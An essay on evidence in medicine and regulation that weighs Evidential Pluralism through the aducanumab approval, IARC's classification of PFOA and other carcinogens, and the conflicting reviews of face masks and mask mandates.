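Aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug that critics of study pluralism cite, also reached patients on the basis of a surrogate. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Its maker, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because early results suggested they would fail. When the company analysed more of the data, it found that patients on the high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In June 2021 the FDA gave the drug accelerated approval because it judged that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. Sung and Holman, whom Jones and colleagues cite, consider the evidence weak. Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024.

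Two later antibodies against amyloid have done better. The FDA fully approved lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024, both after trials that measured patients' decline. In lecanemab's trial of about 1,800 patients, those on the drug declined 0.45 points less on an 18-point scale over 18 months than those on placebo. Doctors disagree about whether patients would notice such a small difference. About one in eight patients on lecanemab had brain swelling that showed up on scans, usually without symptoms.

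These results suggest that clearing amyloid can slow the disease a little, so the idea behind aducanumab had some basis. They don't show that aducanumab worked, because antibodies against the same protein can differ in what they bind to and in the harm they do. No one could have predicted the size of lecanemab's benefit, or weighed it against the risk of swelling, from how much amyloid the drug removed.

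### Whether attention to mechanisms helps drug companies

Howick uses the rhythm drugs to support his complaint that giving weight to mechanisms "plays into the hands of industry". He argues that the pluralists' position would have supported approving the drugs based on a surrogate outcome, and that the pluralists ignore financial conflicts of interest. The philosopher Bennett Holman similarly calls the pluralists' approach "friction-free", because it describes how evidence should support a conclusion but leaves out the companies that produce much of the evidence.

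Yet according to *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, Holman sees the rhythm drugs as a massive example of bias by the companies that paid for research, and doesn't think they show that statistics are better evidence than mechanisms. Maloney's editorial gives this view some support. The FDA had already recognised in its labelling that the drugs could make rhythms worse, but advertisements in medical journals played this down. A reviewer who had looked at all the evidence about how the drugs acted, not just the part that helped to sell them, would have had reason to worry.

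Jones and colleagues make a similar point in their reply. Under Evidential Pluralism, reviewers should examine every relevant study, which leaves less room to pick convenient ones, and assess each mechanistic study for bias as they would a trial. They add that mechanistic studies are often more likely than association studies to be free of industry funding. The rhythm drugs would have failed the theory's standard in 1987, so Howick is wrong that the theory, at least in its current form, would have supported them.

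Jones and colleagues are less convincing on how regulators would apply the theory under pressure. They discuss an objection from Andreoletti and Teira, who distinguish rules from standards. A company can't easily argue its way around a rule such as "approve the drug if two trials are positive", while a standard such as "approve the drug if its effectiveness is established" leaves more to judgement. Jones and colleagues reply that structured procedures can protect judgement from bias. Their example is IARC, which has strict rules on conflicts of interest and assigns different kinds of evidence to different experts. But IARC only classifies hazards, and doesn't decide whether a product can be sold. The FDA's accelerated approval of aducanumab depended on a judgement about what was reasonably likely. A rule requiring two trials that showed slower decline would have kept the drug off the market,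 because it had at most one.

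## How PFOA was classed as a carcinogen on mechanistic evidence

IARC classifies suspected carcinogens by a fixed rule, which leaves less to judgement, but scientists still have to judge the evidence before applying it. For each suspected carcinogen, a working group grades the studies of cancer in people, the studies of cancer in animals and the evidence about mechanisms, then uses a table to convert the three grades into a classification. In 2023 IARC used this procedure to place perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), an industrial chemical present in people's blood all over the world, in the top group, "carcinogenic to humans". The studies of cancer in people were too weak to justify that classification on their own.

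### The grades and the table

IARC's *Preamble 2019* (2019) defines the grades of evidence from human studies. The evidence is *sufficient* if the studies show a positive association with cancer and the working group can rule out chance, bias and confounding "with reasonable confidence". It is *limited* if a causal interpretation is credible but the group can't rule those out, and *inadequate* if the studies are missing, poor or inconsistent.

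Animal evidence is normally sufficient if the agent causes malignant tumours, or a suitable mixture of benign and malignant ones, in two species or in two independent studies of one species. A single well-conducted study can also be enough if both males and females develop tumours.

Mechanistic evidence is *strong* if results from several experimental systems agree and the whole body of evidence is coherent. The group mainly looks for ten *key characteristics*, properties that known human carcinogens often share. They include damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation, suppressing the immune system and causing epigenetic alterations, which change how genes are switched on and off without changing the DNA sequence. The group also records whether the strong evidence comes from exposed people, from human cells or tissues, or only from experimental systems such as laboratory animals.

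The table has two rows that lead to Group 1. Some of the rows below them show how much the grades matter.

| Human studies | Animal studies | Evidence of key characteristics | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Not necessary | Not necessary | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited or inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in exposed people | Group 1, carcinogenic |
| Limited | Sufficient | Strong only in human cells or experimental systems, or weaker | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
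| Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong, in human cells or tissues | Group 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Inadequate | Less than sufficient | Strong, from any source | Group 2B, possibly carcinogenic |

The groups describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the risk, so a Group 1 agent may cause very few cancers. In exceptional cases, a working group may choose a different category from the one the table gives if it explains why.

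### PFOA and its close relative

Manufacturers used PFOA to make fluoropolymers, which give carpets, textiles and food packaging a coating that resists stains, oil and water. It hardly breaks down in the environment, and most people take it in through food and drinking water. *Carcinogenicity of perfluorooctanoic acid and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid* (Zahm, Bonde and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meeting in Lyon where 30 scientists from 11 countries assessed PFOA and PFOS, a related chemical that was common in firefighting foam. The full evaluation, IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Perfluorooctanesulfonic Acid (PFOS)* (2025), gives these grades.

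| Evidence | PFOA | PFOS |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in people | Limited | Inadequate |
| Cancer in animals | Sufficient | Limited |
| Key characteristics | Strong, in exposed people | Strong, in exposed people |
| Classification | Group 1 | Group 2B |

The human evidence on PFOA concerned cancers of the kidney and the testis. Three studies of partly overlapping groups with high exposure found more kidney cancer. One study of people with ordinary background exposure also found more, but two others found no overall association. For testicular cancer, one study that followed individuals and one that compared areas found a positive association, but an American study found none. IARC had graded the human evidence as limited in 2014, when it put PFOA in Group 2B, and the newer studies did not change that grade.

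A single study in rats provided sufficient animal evidence because it found effects in both sexes. Males that ate PFOA in their feed developed tumours of the liver and pancreas. Females developed cancer of the uterus, and their pancreatic tumours also showed a rising trend.

The mechanistic evidence in exposed people concerned two of the ten key characteristics. In several studies, PFOA in mothers' blood was associated with differences in their children's DNA methylation, the chemical tags on DNA that help to control genes. In one study, some of these differences lasted from birth to adolescence. Other studies, including one of workers at a fluorochemical plant and people living nearby, linked PFOA to altered levels of cancer-related microRNAs, which are small molecules that regulate genes. The remaining evidence concerned the immune system. Children and adults with more PFOA in their blood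 had more infections and responded less well to vaccines. Experiments on human cells and rodents also showed weaker immune responses.

These findings put PFOA in Group 1. With limited human evidence and sufficient animal evidence, it would have been in Group 2A if the strong mechanistic evidence had come only from cells and animals. PFOS had the same mechanistic grade but did not reach Group 1, because only female rats developed tumours and its animal evidence was therefore limited. If male rats had developed them too, the table would have put PFOS in Group 1, even though the few studies of cancer in people exposed to it showed no consistent pattern.

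### How good the evidence about PFOA is

The studies of exposed people are mechanistic studies of the claim that PFOA causes cancer, because they test for effects that might lead to cancer. They are also association studies of the claims that PFOA alters methylation and weakens immunity. Nobody assigned mothers to high or low levels of PFOA, so confounders could explain some of the results. The experiments make this less likely for the immune effects, since confounding can't explain why cells in a dish respond similarly.

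It is less clear how much these effects show about cancer. A weakened immune system can raise the risk of some cancers, and IARC has classed several immunosuppressive drugs as carcinogens. But the working group's rationale doesn't trace the steps from a weaker vaccine response to a kidney tumour, or show that the rats' tumours resulted from epigenetic or immune effects.

IARC's rules don't require mechanistic evidence to trace a pathway, the sequence of events by which an agent causes cancer. They distinguish pathways from key characteristics, and quote the US National Academies' view that looking for key characteristics "avoids a narrow focus on specific pathways and hypotheses". A search for all ten key characteristics could find routes to cancer that nobody had proposed, whereas the doctors who prescribed heart-rhythm drugs concentrated on one pathway and missed another. But an agent can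 have a key characteristic without causing cancer. The rules note that some agents that don't cause cancer also produce oxidative stress, a key characteristic that involves chemical damage to cells.

The rule used to be stricter, at least in its wording. From 1991, IARC could place an agent in Group 1 on sufficient animal evidence if there was also strong evidence in exposed people that the agent "acts through a relevant mechanism of carcinogenicity" (quoted in Wilde and Parkkinen 2017, *Extrapolation and the Russo–Williamson thesis*). The 2019 rules instead require strong evidence that the agent exhibits key characteristics. PFOA clearly meets the newer requirement, but it is debatable whether it would have met the older one.

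A commentary, *Understanding IARC's PFOA and PFOS carcinogenicity assessments* (2024), argues that the working group overstated the evidence for both chemicals. One objection is that the associations in human studies were weak and inconsistent. This does little to undermine the classification, because the working group agreed that the human results on PFOA were inconsistent, and the table did not require stronger human evidence. Criticism of the rat study, or of the step from immune effects to cancer, would weaken the case for the classification more.

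### Benzo[a]pyrene and other cases

The case for benzo[a]pyrene, a product of incomplete burning, was much stronger. IARC classed it as a human carcinogen without any human studies of the chemical on its own. Epidemiologists could hardly have isolated its effect, because people take it in as part of mixtures such as soot, coal tar and tobacco smoke. But scientists knew in detail how it acts. Enzymes in the body convert it to a reactive compound called a diolepoxide. This attaches to DNA, forming an adduct, and the damaged DNA then mutates in a characteristic way.

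Researchers found evidence of these steps in people as well as in mice. Chimney sweeps and coke-oven workers had the adducts. Lung tumours from non-smokers who had breathed coal smoke had *KRAS* mutations similar to those in the tumours of mice given benzo[a]pyrene. For PFOA, by comparison, the working group had evidence of effects that might contribute to cancer, but it could not trace the steps from the chemical to the tumour.

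Better knowledge of a mechanism can change a classification even when the human studies stay much the same. Williamson gives the example of aristolochic acid, which occurs in some Chinese herbal medicines. In 2002 IARC had evidence that these medicines caused cancer, but only limited human evidence about the acid itself. A later working group had few new human studies but much more evidence about the mechanism, and put the acid in Group 1.

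Talc, which IARC assessed in 2024, had the same grades as PFOA for human and animal evidence. Its mechanistic evidence was strong in human cells and experimental systems but not in exposed people, so IARC put it in Group 2A.

### From rats to people

A working group that uses tumours in rats as evidence about people faces what Daniel Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. If researchers already knew enough about people to judge whether findings in rats apply to them, the rat studies would seem to add nothing.

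Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers work out the animal mechanism step by step, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. An early difference matters only if it affects later stages. If every route to the tumour passes through one late stage, researchers may be able to save a lot of work by concentrating on that stage.

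Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that some moulds produce on food crops. It affects rats and mice very differently, so toxicologists wanted to know which was the better model for humans. In the first stage of metabolism, all three species turn the toxin into the same product. In the second stage, mice make that product harmless very efficiently, but rats and humans don't. In rats, the product then binds to DNA and causes a particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans.

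Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, raise four objections to using mechanisms in this way. Researchers may have missed some of the mechanisms, as the doctors did with the heart-rhythm drugs, and an unknown mechanism may bypass the stage that Steel tells them to check. Laboratory results may not hold in patients. For example, the herbal remedy St John's wort increases the activity of liver enzymes that break down many steroids, but a clinical study suggested that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroid hormones. Mechanisms can also have opposite effects in different people, as when drugs for epilepsy cause seizures.

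Howick and colleagues' last objection is that Steel hasn't escaped the circle. He needs human studies to show that the first stage of aflatoxin's metabolism is similar in people, and more to show that the second stage is. They argue that these studies make the animal studies redundant.

This last objection is the least convincing of the four. The human studies in Steel's example showed how human blood and cells handle aflatoxin, but not that people who eat it get cancer. Howick and colleagues themselves complain that one of the studies Steel cites used only blood samples. The rats are therefore still useful. Both kinds of evidence are needed, because the rats show what happens at the end of the process and the human samples show whether people resemble rats in the earlier steps.

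The possibility of a missing mechanism is a more serious problem, because people might have some protection that rats lack. Wilde and Parkkinen suggest that researchers can reduce this risk by testing many species. If a chemical causes cancer in only one species, a peculiarity of that species may be responsible. Benzo[a]pyrene causes tumours in mice, rats, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits, monkeys, newts and ducks, so the effect probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of any one species.

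A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much this helps. Suppose we know nothing about what share of species are susceptible to a chemical, and treat humans as one more species drawn at random. If all of the *n* species tested so far have developed tumours, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next one will too at

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula gives 2/3 after one species and 9/10 after eight. The real figures could be higher or lower, because mammals are related and scientists don't choose species at random. The formula also ignores what is known about the mechanism. Still, it shows why eight species are better than one, and why even eight wouldn't be conclusive without evidence from human tissues.

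IARC graded the animal evidence for PFOA as sufficient on the basis of rats alone, and two differences make it harder to apply those results to people. People take several years to eliminate half the PFOA in their bodies, while laboratory animals take between hours and months. PFOA also acts on a receptor called PPARα, which is involved in peroxisome proliferation, the process that led IARC to lower its rating of the plasticiser DEHP for a time. The rats had tumours of the pancreas and uterus as well as the liver, so some evidence would remain even if a critic dismissed the liver tumours as irrelevant to people because of that process.

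The inference from rats to humans is easier because IARC asks only whether an agent can cause cancer. Steel notes that predicting the size of an effect requires a much closer match between mechanisms than predicting that an effect will occur. PFOA stays in the body for different lengths of time in rats and humans, so rats could be a very poor guide to the number of human cancers and still be useful as evidence that some occur.

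Howick and colleagues accept that mechanisms sometimes help with extrapolation, often by showing when not to extrapolate. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients after doctors began prescribing it. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail old people have weaker livers, so doctors should have suspected a problem.

The same difficulty arises with social programmes. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, severe malnutrition among the youngest children fell by at least a third after a nutrition programme gave food and advice to mothers and young children. A similar project in Bangladesh achieved little. Families often used the food to replace meals or gave it to other members, and the advice went to mothers although men did the shopping and mothers-in-law often ran the household. Steel's method would have led planners to examine the stage between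 handing out food and feeding the child. But Howick and colleagues warn that a remedy based on this explanation might have backfired too. If the project had excluded husbands and mothers-in-law, they might have taken their resentment out on the mothers.

### What the table implies for the Russo–Williamson thesis

Russo and Williamson cited IARC in 2007 as an institution that recognises the "equal importance" of both kinds of evidence. The top row of the table seems to contradict them, since mechanistic evidence is "not necessary" if the human studies are sufficient. Wilde and Parkkinen discuss such a case from 2015, when IARC classed processed meat as carcinogenic because of studies linking it to bowel cancer. On one reading, IARC doesn't follow the thesis. The philosophers Bert Leuridan and Erik Weber read IARC's procedures this way and think it should change them, using mechanistic evidence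 to exclude confounding more reliably.

On the other reading, the top row satisfies the thesis. Williamson argues that human studies can establish that a mechanism exists if they are good enough to rule out chance, bias and confounding. The studies of processed meat seem to be good enough. The majority of the working group thought that consistent results from many populations made the other explanations unlikely.

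IARC's definitions fit the second reading better. Under its rules, coherence with biological knowledge also supports a causal interpretation of human studies, so mechanisms can influence the grade for human evidence before anyone consults the table. But the second reading is awkward for Williamson, because IARC has made a general rule out of what he considers a rare exception.

The second row raises the opposite problem. Benzo[a]pyrene reached Group 1 although nobody had measured a correlation between that chemical and cancer in people. Wilde and Parkkinen argue that the classification still relied on difference-making evidence. On their account, animal studies established a correlation in animals, and knowledge of the shared mechanism allowed IARC to extend it to humans. They reject the suggestion that the mechanistic evidence established the correlation by itself, because human biology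 is too complex for such evidence to rule out masking.

Their defence works reasonably well for benzo[a]pyrene, where the animal evidence covers eight species and the mechanism is well understood, but less well for PFOA. Some direct evidence shows a correlation in people, but the working group could not rule out other explanations for it. The animal grade depended on one species, and the mechanistic evidence did not establish that rats and humans share a pathway to cancer. Supporters of the thesis could say that the combined evidence established both a correlation and a mechanism in people. I think they could more naturally say that IARC acted sensibly but set a lower standard than theirs.

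PFOS is a better example for them. IARC classed it only as "possibly carcinogenic" because there was strong evidence of key characteristics of carcinogens in exposed people, but not sufficient evidence of cancer from human or animal studies. Under IARC's classification table, mechanistic evidence alone cannot put an agent in Group 1.

### The charge of false positives

Some epidemiologists think that their field and IARC identify too many carcinogens. In *False-Positive Results in Cancer Epidemiology* (2008), Paolo Boffetta and colleagues described associations that had attracted attention but that later studies failed to confirm, and called for more modesty about such findings. Critics of IARC have similarly complained that its working groups overlook weaknesses in studies and that some members are biased in favour of positive results.

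Neil Pearce and more than a hundred other scientists replied in *IARC Monographs* (2015) that they had examined the criticisms and found them unconvincing. In their view, IARC's procedures produce a balanced assessment, and some scientists' disagreement with particular classifications doesn't show that the process has failed.

The overall numbers don't settle the dispute. IARC has put slightly over half of the more than 1,000 agents it has evaluated in Groups 1, 2A or 2B. But it chooses agents that people already have some reason to suspect, and Group 2B means only that an agent might cause cancer. IARC also has some protection against chance findings in human studies, because under its rules a single study in one population is almost never enough.

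The route used to classify PFOA has less protection against false alarms, because one animal study can be enough if it finds tumours in both sexes. Suppose a study tested for 20 kinds of tumour in each sex, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests were independent, a harmless chemical would produce at least one false alarm in a given sex about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), and in both sexes about 41% of the time. False alarms should be considerably rarer in real studies, because many tumours are too rare in rats to produce one easily and scientists consider whether tumours increase with the dose. PFOA was also associated with tumours at several sites. Even so, a second study in another species would be a useful check.

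Trying harder to avoid false positives can produce false negatives. In 1987 IARC considered acrylonitrile, a chemical used to make plastics, a probable human carcinogen. By 1999 newer studies suggested that smoking explained the earlier associations with cancer, and IARC lowered the rating. In 2024 it put acrylonitrile in Group 1 because it judged that there was sufficient evidence that the chemical causes lung cancer in people.

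## Two ways of reviewing the evidence on face masks

IARC uses animal and mechanistic studies partly because nobody can run trials of suspected carcinogens. Reviewers of medical treatments usually have trials, and many of them consider little other evidence. During the Covid-19 pandemic, this difference led to different conclusions about face masks. In 2023 a review for Cochrane, a network that publishes reviews of health research, found no clear benefit from medical masks in randomised trials. In 2025 the philosophers Alexandra Trofimov and Jon Williamson also considered observational and mechanistic studies, and concluded that laws requiring masks reduce Covid infections, hospital admissions and deaths.

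### Why trials rank above reasoning about mechanisms

Evidence-based medicine began as a reaction against relying on senior doctors' judgement, or "eminence-based medicine". Jones and colleagues explain why its supporters distrusted that judgement. Doctors drew on experience with their own patients, but they couldn't detect a small effect in so few people, and someone who recovers after a treatment might have recovered anyway. Doctors also reasoned from mechanisms, which are easy to misjudge, as the heart-rhythm drugs showed. A large comparative study can detect a small effect even if nobody understands how the treatment works.

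The usual hierarchy of evidence puts reviews that pool several trials at the top, followed by single trials, observational studies, mechanistic evidence and expert opinion. Trials rank above observational studies because randomisation controls for unknown confounders. Pooled reviews rank above single trials because one trial may be too small, and because companies have an interest in publishing only favourable results. The ranking assumes other things are equal, but they often aren't. A large, careful observational study can be better evidence than a small, badly run trial.

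Jones and colleagues object that ranking mechanistic studies below trials is a category error, since a randomised trial can be a mechanistic study. They are right about hierarchies that list mechanistic studies as a separate design. The objection is weaker against the Oxford ranking, which puts mechanism-based reasoning at the bottom, because such reasoning is a kind of inference rather than a study design.

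### The Cochrane review

*Physical interventions to interrupt or reduce the spread of respiratory viruses* (Jefferson, Dooley and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 78 randomised trials of measures such as hand-washing, distancing and masks. Twelve of the trials compared medical masks with no masks, ten in the community and two among health workers.

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Risk with masks ÷ risk without (95% confidence interval) | Cases per 1,000 without and with masks |
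|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness resembling flu or Covid | 9 | 276,917 | 0.95 (0.84 to 1.09) | 160 and 152 |
| Flu or Covid confirmed by a laboratory | 6 | 13,919 | 1.01 (0.72 to 1.42) | 40 and 40 |

They concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to either outcome, and rated the certainty of both results as moderate. They lowered the rating for the first because participants knew whether they were wearing masks, and for the second because its confidence interval was wide.

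The trials had other limitations. Many took place in ordinary flu seasons, when less virus was circulating than during the pandemic, and many participants didn't wear their masks. In a trial in Sydney households, 38% of people given surgical masks said they wore them most or all of the time on the first day, and 31% on the fifth. Jefferson and colleagues said that such problems made it hard to draw firm conclusions.

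Many people nevertheless took the review to show that masks don't work. In the *Spectator*, Heneghan and Jefferson, the review's first author, wrote that it had found "no effect" on laboratory-confirmed infections. That goes further than the review, because the confidence interval includes a 28% reduction. Cochrane's editor-in-chief had to issue a clarification.

### Three questions and two trials

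Three questions about masks could have different answers: whether a mask protects its wearer, whether wearing masks reduces the spread of a virus, and whether a law requiring masks reduces infections. A mask might stop much of the virus that an infected person breathes out but do less to protect a healthy wearer, and a law can't reduce infections through mask-wearing if people ignore it. Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol*, their plan for a new review of masks, point out that most trials measured only the protection of the wearer.

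The best-known trial of that kind took place in Denmark in spring 2020. Henning Bundgaard and colleagues randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to two groups. One received free surgical masks and advice to wear them outside the home, and the other received neither. Among those who completed the trial, 42 of 2,392 people in the mask group caught the virus over the next month (1.8%), compared with 53 of 2,470 in the other group (2.1%). The result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in infections to a 23% increase. Only 46% of the mask group said they had fully followed the advice. The trial didn't measure whether the masks protected anyone else.

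In Bangladesh, Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran a trial in 600 villages with about 342,000 adults. In a randomly chosen half of the villages, they gave out masks and encouraged people to wear them. About 42% of people there wore masks properly, compared with 13% in the other villages. Covid infections with symptoms were 9% less common (0.68% of adults against 0.76%), with a confidence interval from 0 to 18%. In the villages that received surgical masks, the reduction was 11% overall and 35% among people over 60. Because whole villages wore more masks, the trial could measure protection of other people as well as of the wearers, though it tested a campaign to promote masks rather than a law requiring them.

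Low uptake makes masks look less effective than they are. Suppose that a mask cuts the wearer's risk by a share *e* and does nothing for others. If a share p₁ of people wear masks in the villages with the campaign and p₀ in the others, the ratio of the risks is

(1 − e·p₁) / (1 − e·p₀).

With p₁ = 0.42, p₀ = 0.13 and e = 0.3, the ratio is 0.91, which is what the trial found. So a 9% reduction across the villages could come from masks that cut each wearer's risk by 30%, or by somewhat less if they also protect others. A government planning a similar campaign needs the 9% figure, while someone deciding whether to wear a mask needs to know how much it would reduce their own risk.

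### Reviewing a mandate step by step

Evidential Pluralism provides a procedure for reviewing evidence, and its supporters call the medical version EBM+. In *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, Williamson (2021) explains that reviewers start with association studies and can stop there if those settle the question. Otherwise they divide the proposed mechanism into specific hypotheses, find studies that test each one and grade the results. The causal claim then gets the lower of two grades, one for the correlation and one for the existence of some mechanism.

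Trofimov and Williamson (2025), in *Applying evidential pluralism to evidence-based law*, applied this approach to mask mandates, a sugar tax and a ban on using hand-held phones while driving. For masks, their correlation claim was that mandates are associated with fewer symptomatic infections after adjustment for confounders. The association studies they considered included comparisons of US states and of 188 countries, and these consistently linked mandates to fewer infections. They judged the correlation established, but some confounding might have remained, so they then examined the mechanism.

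Their proposed mechanism had two links: mandates make more people wear masks, and this reduces infections and therefore hospital admissions and deaths. For the first link, they used surveys in Australia, Britain and the United States, and a study of 109,999 Americans that found a threefold increase in mask-wearing under local mandates. They judged this link only provisionally established because the studies didn't represent the rest of the world well enough.

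They treated the Cochrane review as inconclusive about the link from mask-wearing to infections. A review of four trials and 71 observational studies favoured masks, as did a comparison of 196 countries. A laboratory experiment showed that the virus can remain infectious in the air for hours. They thought this evidence, taken together, established the link.

| Claim | Grade |
|---|---|
| Mandates are correlated with fewer infections | Established |
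| Mandates increase mask-wearing | Provisionally established |
| Mask-wearing reduces infections | Established |
| The whole proposed mechanism operates | Provisionally established |
| Some mechanism links mandates to fewer infections | Established |
| Mandates reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths | Established |

When the question is whether mask mandates work, trials of mask-wearing count as mechanistic studies, because they test one link between a mandate and its effect. Anyone who refused to consider mechanistic studies of mandates would therefore have to ignore the Cochrane review. The same trials would be association studies if the question were whether masks protect their wearers.

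Trofimov and Williamson also looked for a counteracting mechanism, which doctors had failed to do with the heart-rhythm drugs. People who wear masks might feel safe and stop keeping their distance. Jones, Trofimov and colleagues (2024) report in *How should we integrate diverse evidence when evaluating policies?* that the evidence counts against this. King's College London's *Existing evidence suggests face coverings do not lead to false sense* reports limited evidence that wearing masks doesn't reduce hand washing. In the Bangladeshi villages that had the campaign, people were slightly more likely to keep their distance.

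The correlation is harder to establish. Governments often introduced mandates alongside other restrictions, when cases were rising and people were already becoming more careful out of worry, so infections might have fallen without the mandate. Jones and colleagues note that two of the association studies didn't control for how well people complied, but the caution that nobody measured is a bigger problem. Compliance is part of the mechanism, so controlling for it could have hidden some of the mandate's effect.

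That problem also affects the grade for the mechanism. The proposed mechanism was only provisionally established, but the association studies raised the grade for the broader claim, that *some* mechanism exists, to "established". The mechanistic studies also increased confidence in the correlation. Each kind of study can legitimately support the other, but if public caution produced the correlation, the grades for both the correlation and the mechanism would be too high.

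Even if the final verdict is right, masks might not be what reduces infections. A mandate could reduce infections by frightening people into staying at home, even if masks were useless. Trofimov and Williamson's evidence on mask-wearing makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but the association studies can't rule it out.

Their verdict also doesn't specify how large the benefit is. Jefferson and colleagues' best estimate for flu-like illness was a 5% reduction, or 8 fewer cases per 1,000 people, which they called little or no difference. A mandate that achieved this reduction would still count as effective under Evidential Pluralism, so the two reviews contradict each other less than they appear to. Small reductions can also add up in an epidemic. If masks cut the number of people each patient infects by 5%, the tenth round of infections would be about 40% smaller than without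 masks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The Danish trial couldn't have measured such an effect, because it followed scattered individuals for only a month.

### Whether different biases check one another

Jones and colleagues argue that combining different kinds of studies protects reviewers from bias. People answering a survey may misremember, and an observational study may be confounded, but it would be a coincidence if both problems produced the same wrong answer.

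Adding studies strengthens the evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose a study has an 80% chance of favouring masks if they work, and a 30% chance if they don't. If we start with even odds, one favourable study raises the probability that masks work to 73%. Three favourable studies with unrelated biases raise it to 95%. But if the three studies share the same flaws and always give the same result, the probability stays at 73%.

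Some of the errors in the mandate review probably weren't independent. National differences in caution could have distorted both the comparison of 188 countries, which supported the correlation, and the comparison of 196 countries, which supported the link between mask-wearing and infections. The surveys and the American study of mask-wearing had different weaknesses, but worried communities may have been more likely both to adopt mandates and to wear masks without them. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers in every field tend to publish positive results.

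The laboratory experiment on airborne virus is more independent, since public caution can't affect how long a virus survives in the air. But it tested a background condition for masks to work, not whether they prevent infections. Studies of different links can't confirm one another the way studies of the same link can. A reviewer who is 90% sure of each of two links, and treats them as independent, should be only 81% sure of both.

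Williamson describes association and mechanistic studies as "better than independent witnesses, because they make up for one another's deficiencies". That is a good reason to use both, but reviewers still have to check whether the particular studies they choose share a bias.

### More judgements, and tools for making them

A pluralist review requires reviewers to grade several claims, which may give them more opportunities to reach the conclusion they want. But conventional reviews also depend on judgement. Greenhalgh, Ratnayake and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis challenges in complex evidence*, examined 66 systematic reviews of masks. Thirty-seven concluded that masks reduce transmission or that respirators, which filter better, work better than medical masks. The other 29 found no benefit or no definite answer. The reviews drew on about 300 studies, only 26 of them randomised trials.

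Eleven of the reviews used the same Thai study of people who had been in contact with Covid patients. Three gave it 8 or 9 out of 9 for quality, while another called it poor. Two reviews that used the same checklist gave it 12 points and the equivalent of 4. Of the three that used ROBINS-I, a more detailed tool for assessing bias in non-randomised studies, two found a serious risk of bias and one a moderate risk.

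This analysis, which Williamson co-authored, counters the criticism that only pluralists rely on judgement. But it also raises a problem for pluralists, because reviewers who disagree this much about one observational study could disagree even more when asked to assess many more kinds of evidence.

Greenhalgh and colleagues want reviewers to explain their ratings and state the direction of each bias, which can be difficult. Some of the people counted as not having Covid in the Thai study had never been tested, and Greenhalgh and colleagues thought that any undetected infections would make masks look less effective. But when they assumed that half of the untested people had been infected, the adjusted odds ratio rose from 0.23 to 0.26, so masks looked slightly less effective after the correction.

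Jones and colleagues list tools that reviewers could use for mechanistic studies, depending on the design.

| Kind of study | Tool |
|---|---|
| Randomised trials | RoB 2 |
| Non-randomised trials | ROBINS-I V2 |
| Experiments on cells or in test tubes | OHAT or SciRAP |
| Interviews and other qualitative research | GRADE-CERQual |
| Prediction models | PROBAST |
| Simulations of many interacting people | No suitable tool yet |

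With RoB 2, reviewers work out a trial's risk of bias by answering a series of questions about it. Jones and colleagues suggest a similar questionnaire for simulations. Reviewers would ask whether the modellers had justified their assumptions about people's behaviour, tested the model against representative data, and checked whether small changes altered the results. Experts would then revise the questionnaire over several anonymous rounds, and different reviewers would try it out to see whether they agreed.

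Jones and colleagues' list has a gap in its coverage of studies that compare whole populations, such as countries with and without mask mandates. Epidemiologists call these studies "ecological", but of the two tools listed for ecological studies, ROBITT is for trends in the science of ecology and the other comes from environmental research. Some earlier mask reviewers had to adapt tools themselves. Trofimov and Williamson used no formal tools and relied on weaknesses reported in the studies or pointed out by other researchers.

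### The case for keeping to trials

Jones and colleagues accuse conventional reviewers who consider only trials of cherry-picking. This is unfair to the Cochrane review. Cherry-picking means choosing studies for their results, and Cochrane's rule would have excluded an observational study whether or not it favoured masks. Jefferson and colleagues also described their search in detail. Trofimov and Williamson did not search systematically, so readers can't tell how many unfavourable studies they missed. Jones and colleagues describe their review as a proof of concept and say that a full review should do better.

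Observational studies may also exaggerate the benefits of masks. *Exact Inference for Random Effects Meta-Analyses for Small, Sparse Data* describes a 2020 review by Chu and colleagues that pooled 29 studies and found that masks cut the risk by about two-thirds. This differs from Cochrane's 5% partly because of setting, since Chu and colleagues included studies of health workers. Confounding may also explain some of the difference. In the Thai study, people who wore masks also washed their hands more, kept their distance more and spent less time close to others.

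Defenders of trials can also criticise the Bangladesh trial's evidence for masks. *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* (2024) argues that laboratory-confirmed infections are the most reliable outcome. The Bangladesh trial used blood tests only for people who had reported symptoms. If the campaign made people less likely to report a cough, some of the 9% reduction might not be real.

Jefferson and colleagues call for larger and better trials, but these would be hard to run. Participants would know whether they were wearing a mask, and Greenhalgh and colleagues note that many scholars think it would be unethical to leave very vulnerable people without one. *Understanding and addressing the obstacles to a trial of face masks*, a 2026 study of whether a trial in schools would be feasible, identifies poor adherence as one of the biggest limitations of existing trials. Still, the Bangladesh trial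 showed that researchers can randomise whole communities. A government introducing a mandate in stages could test the mandate itself by choosing at random which districts go first.

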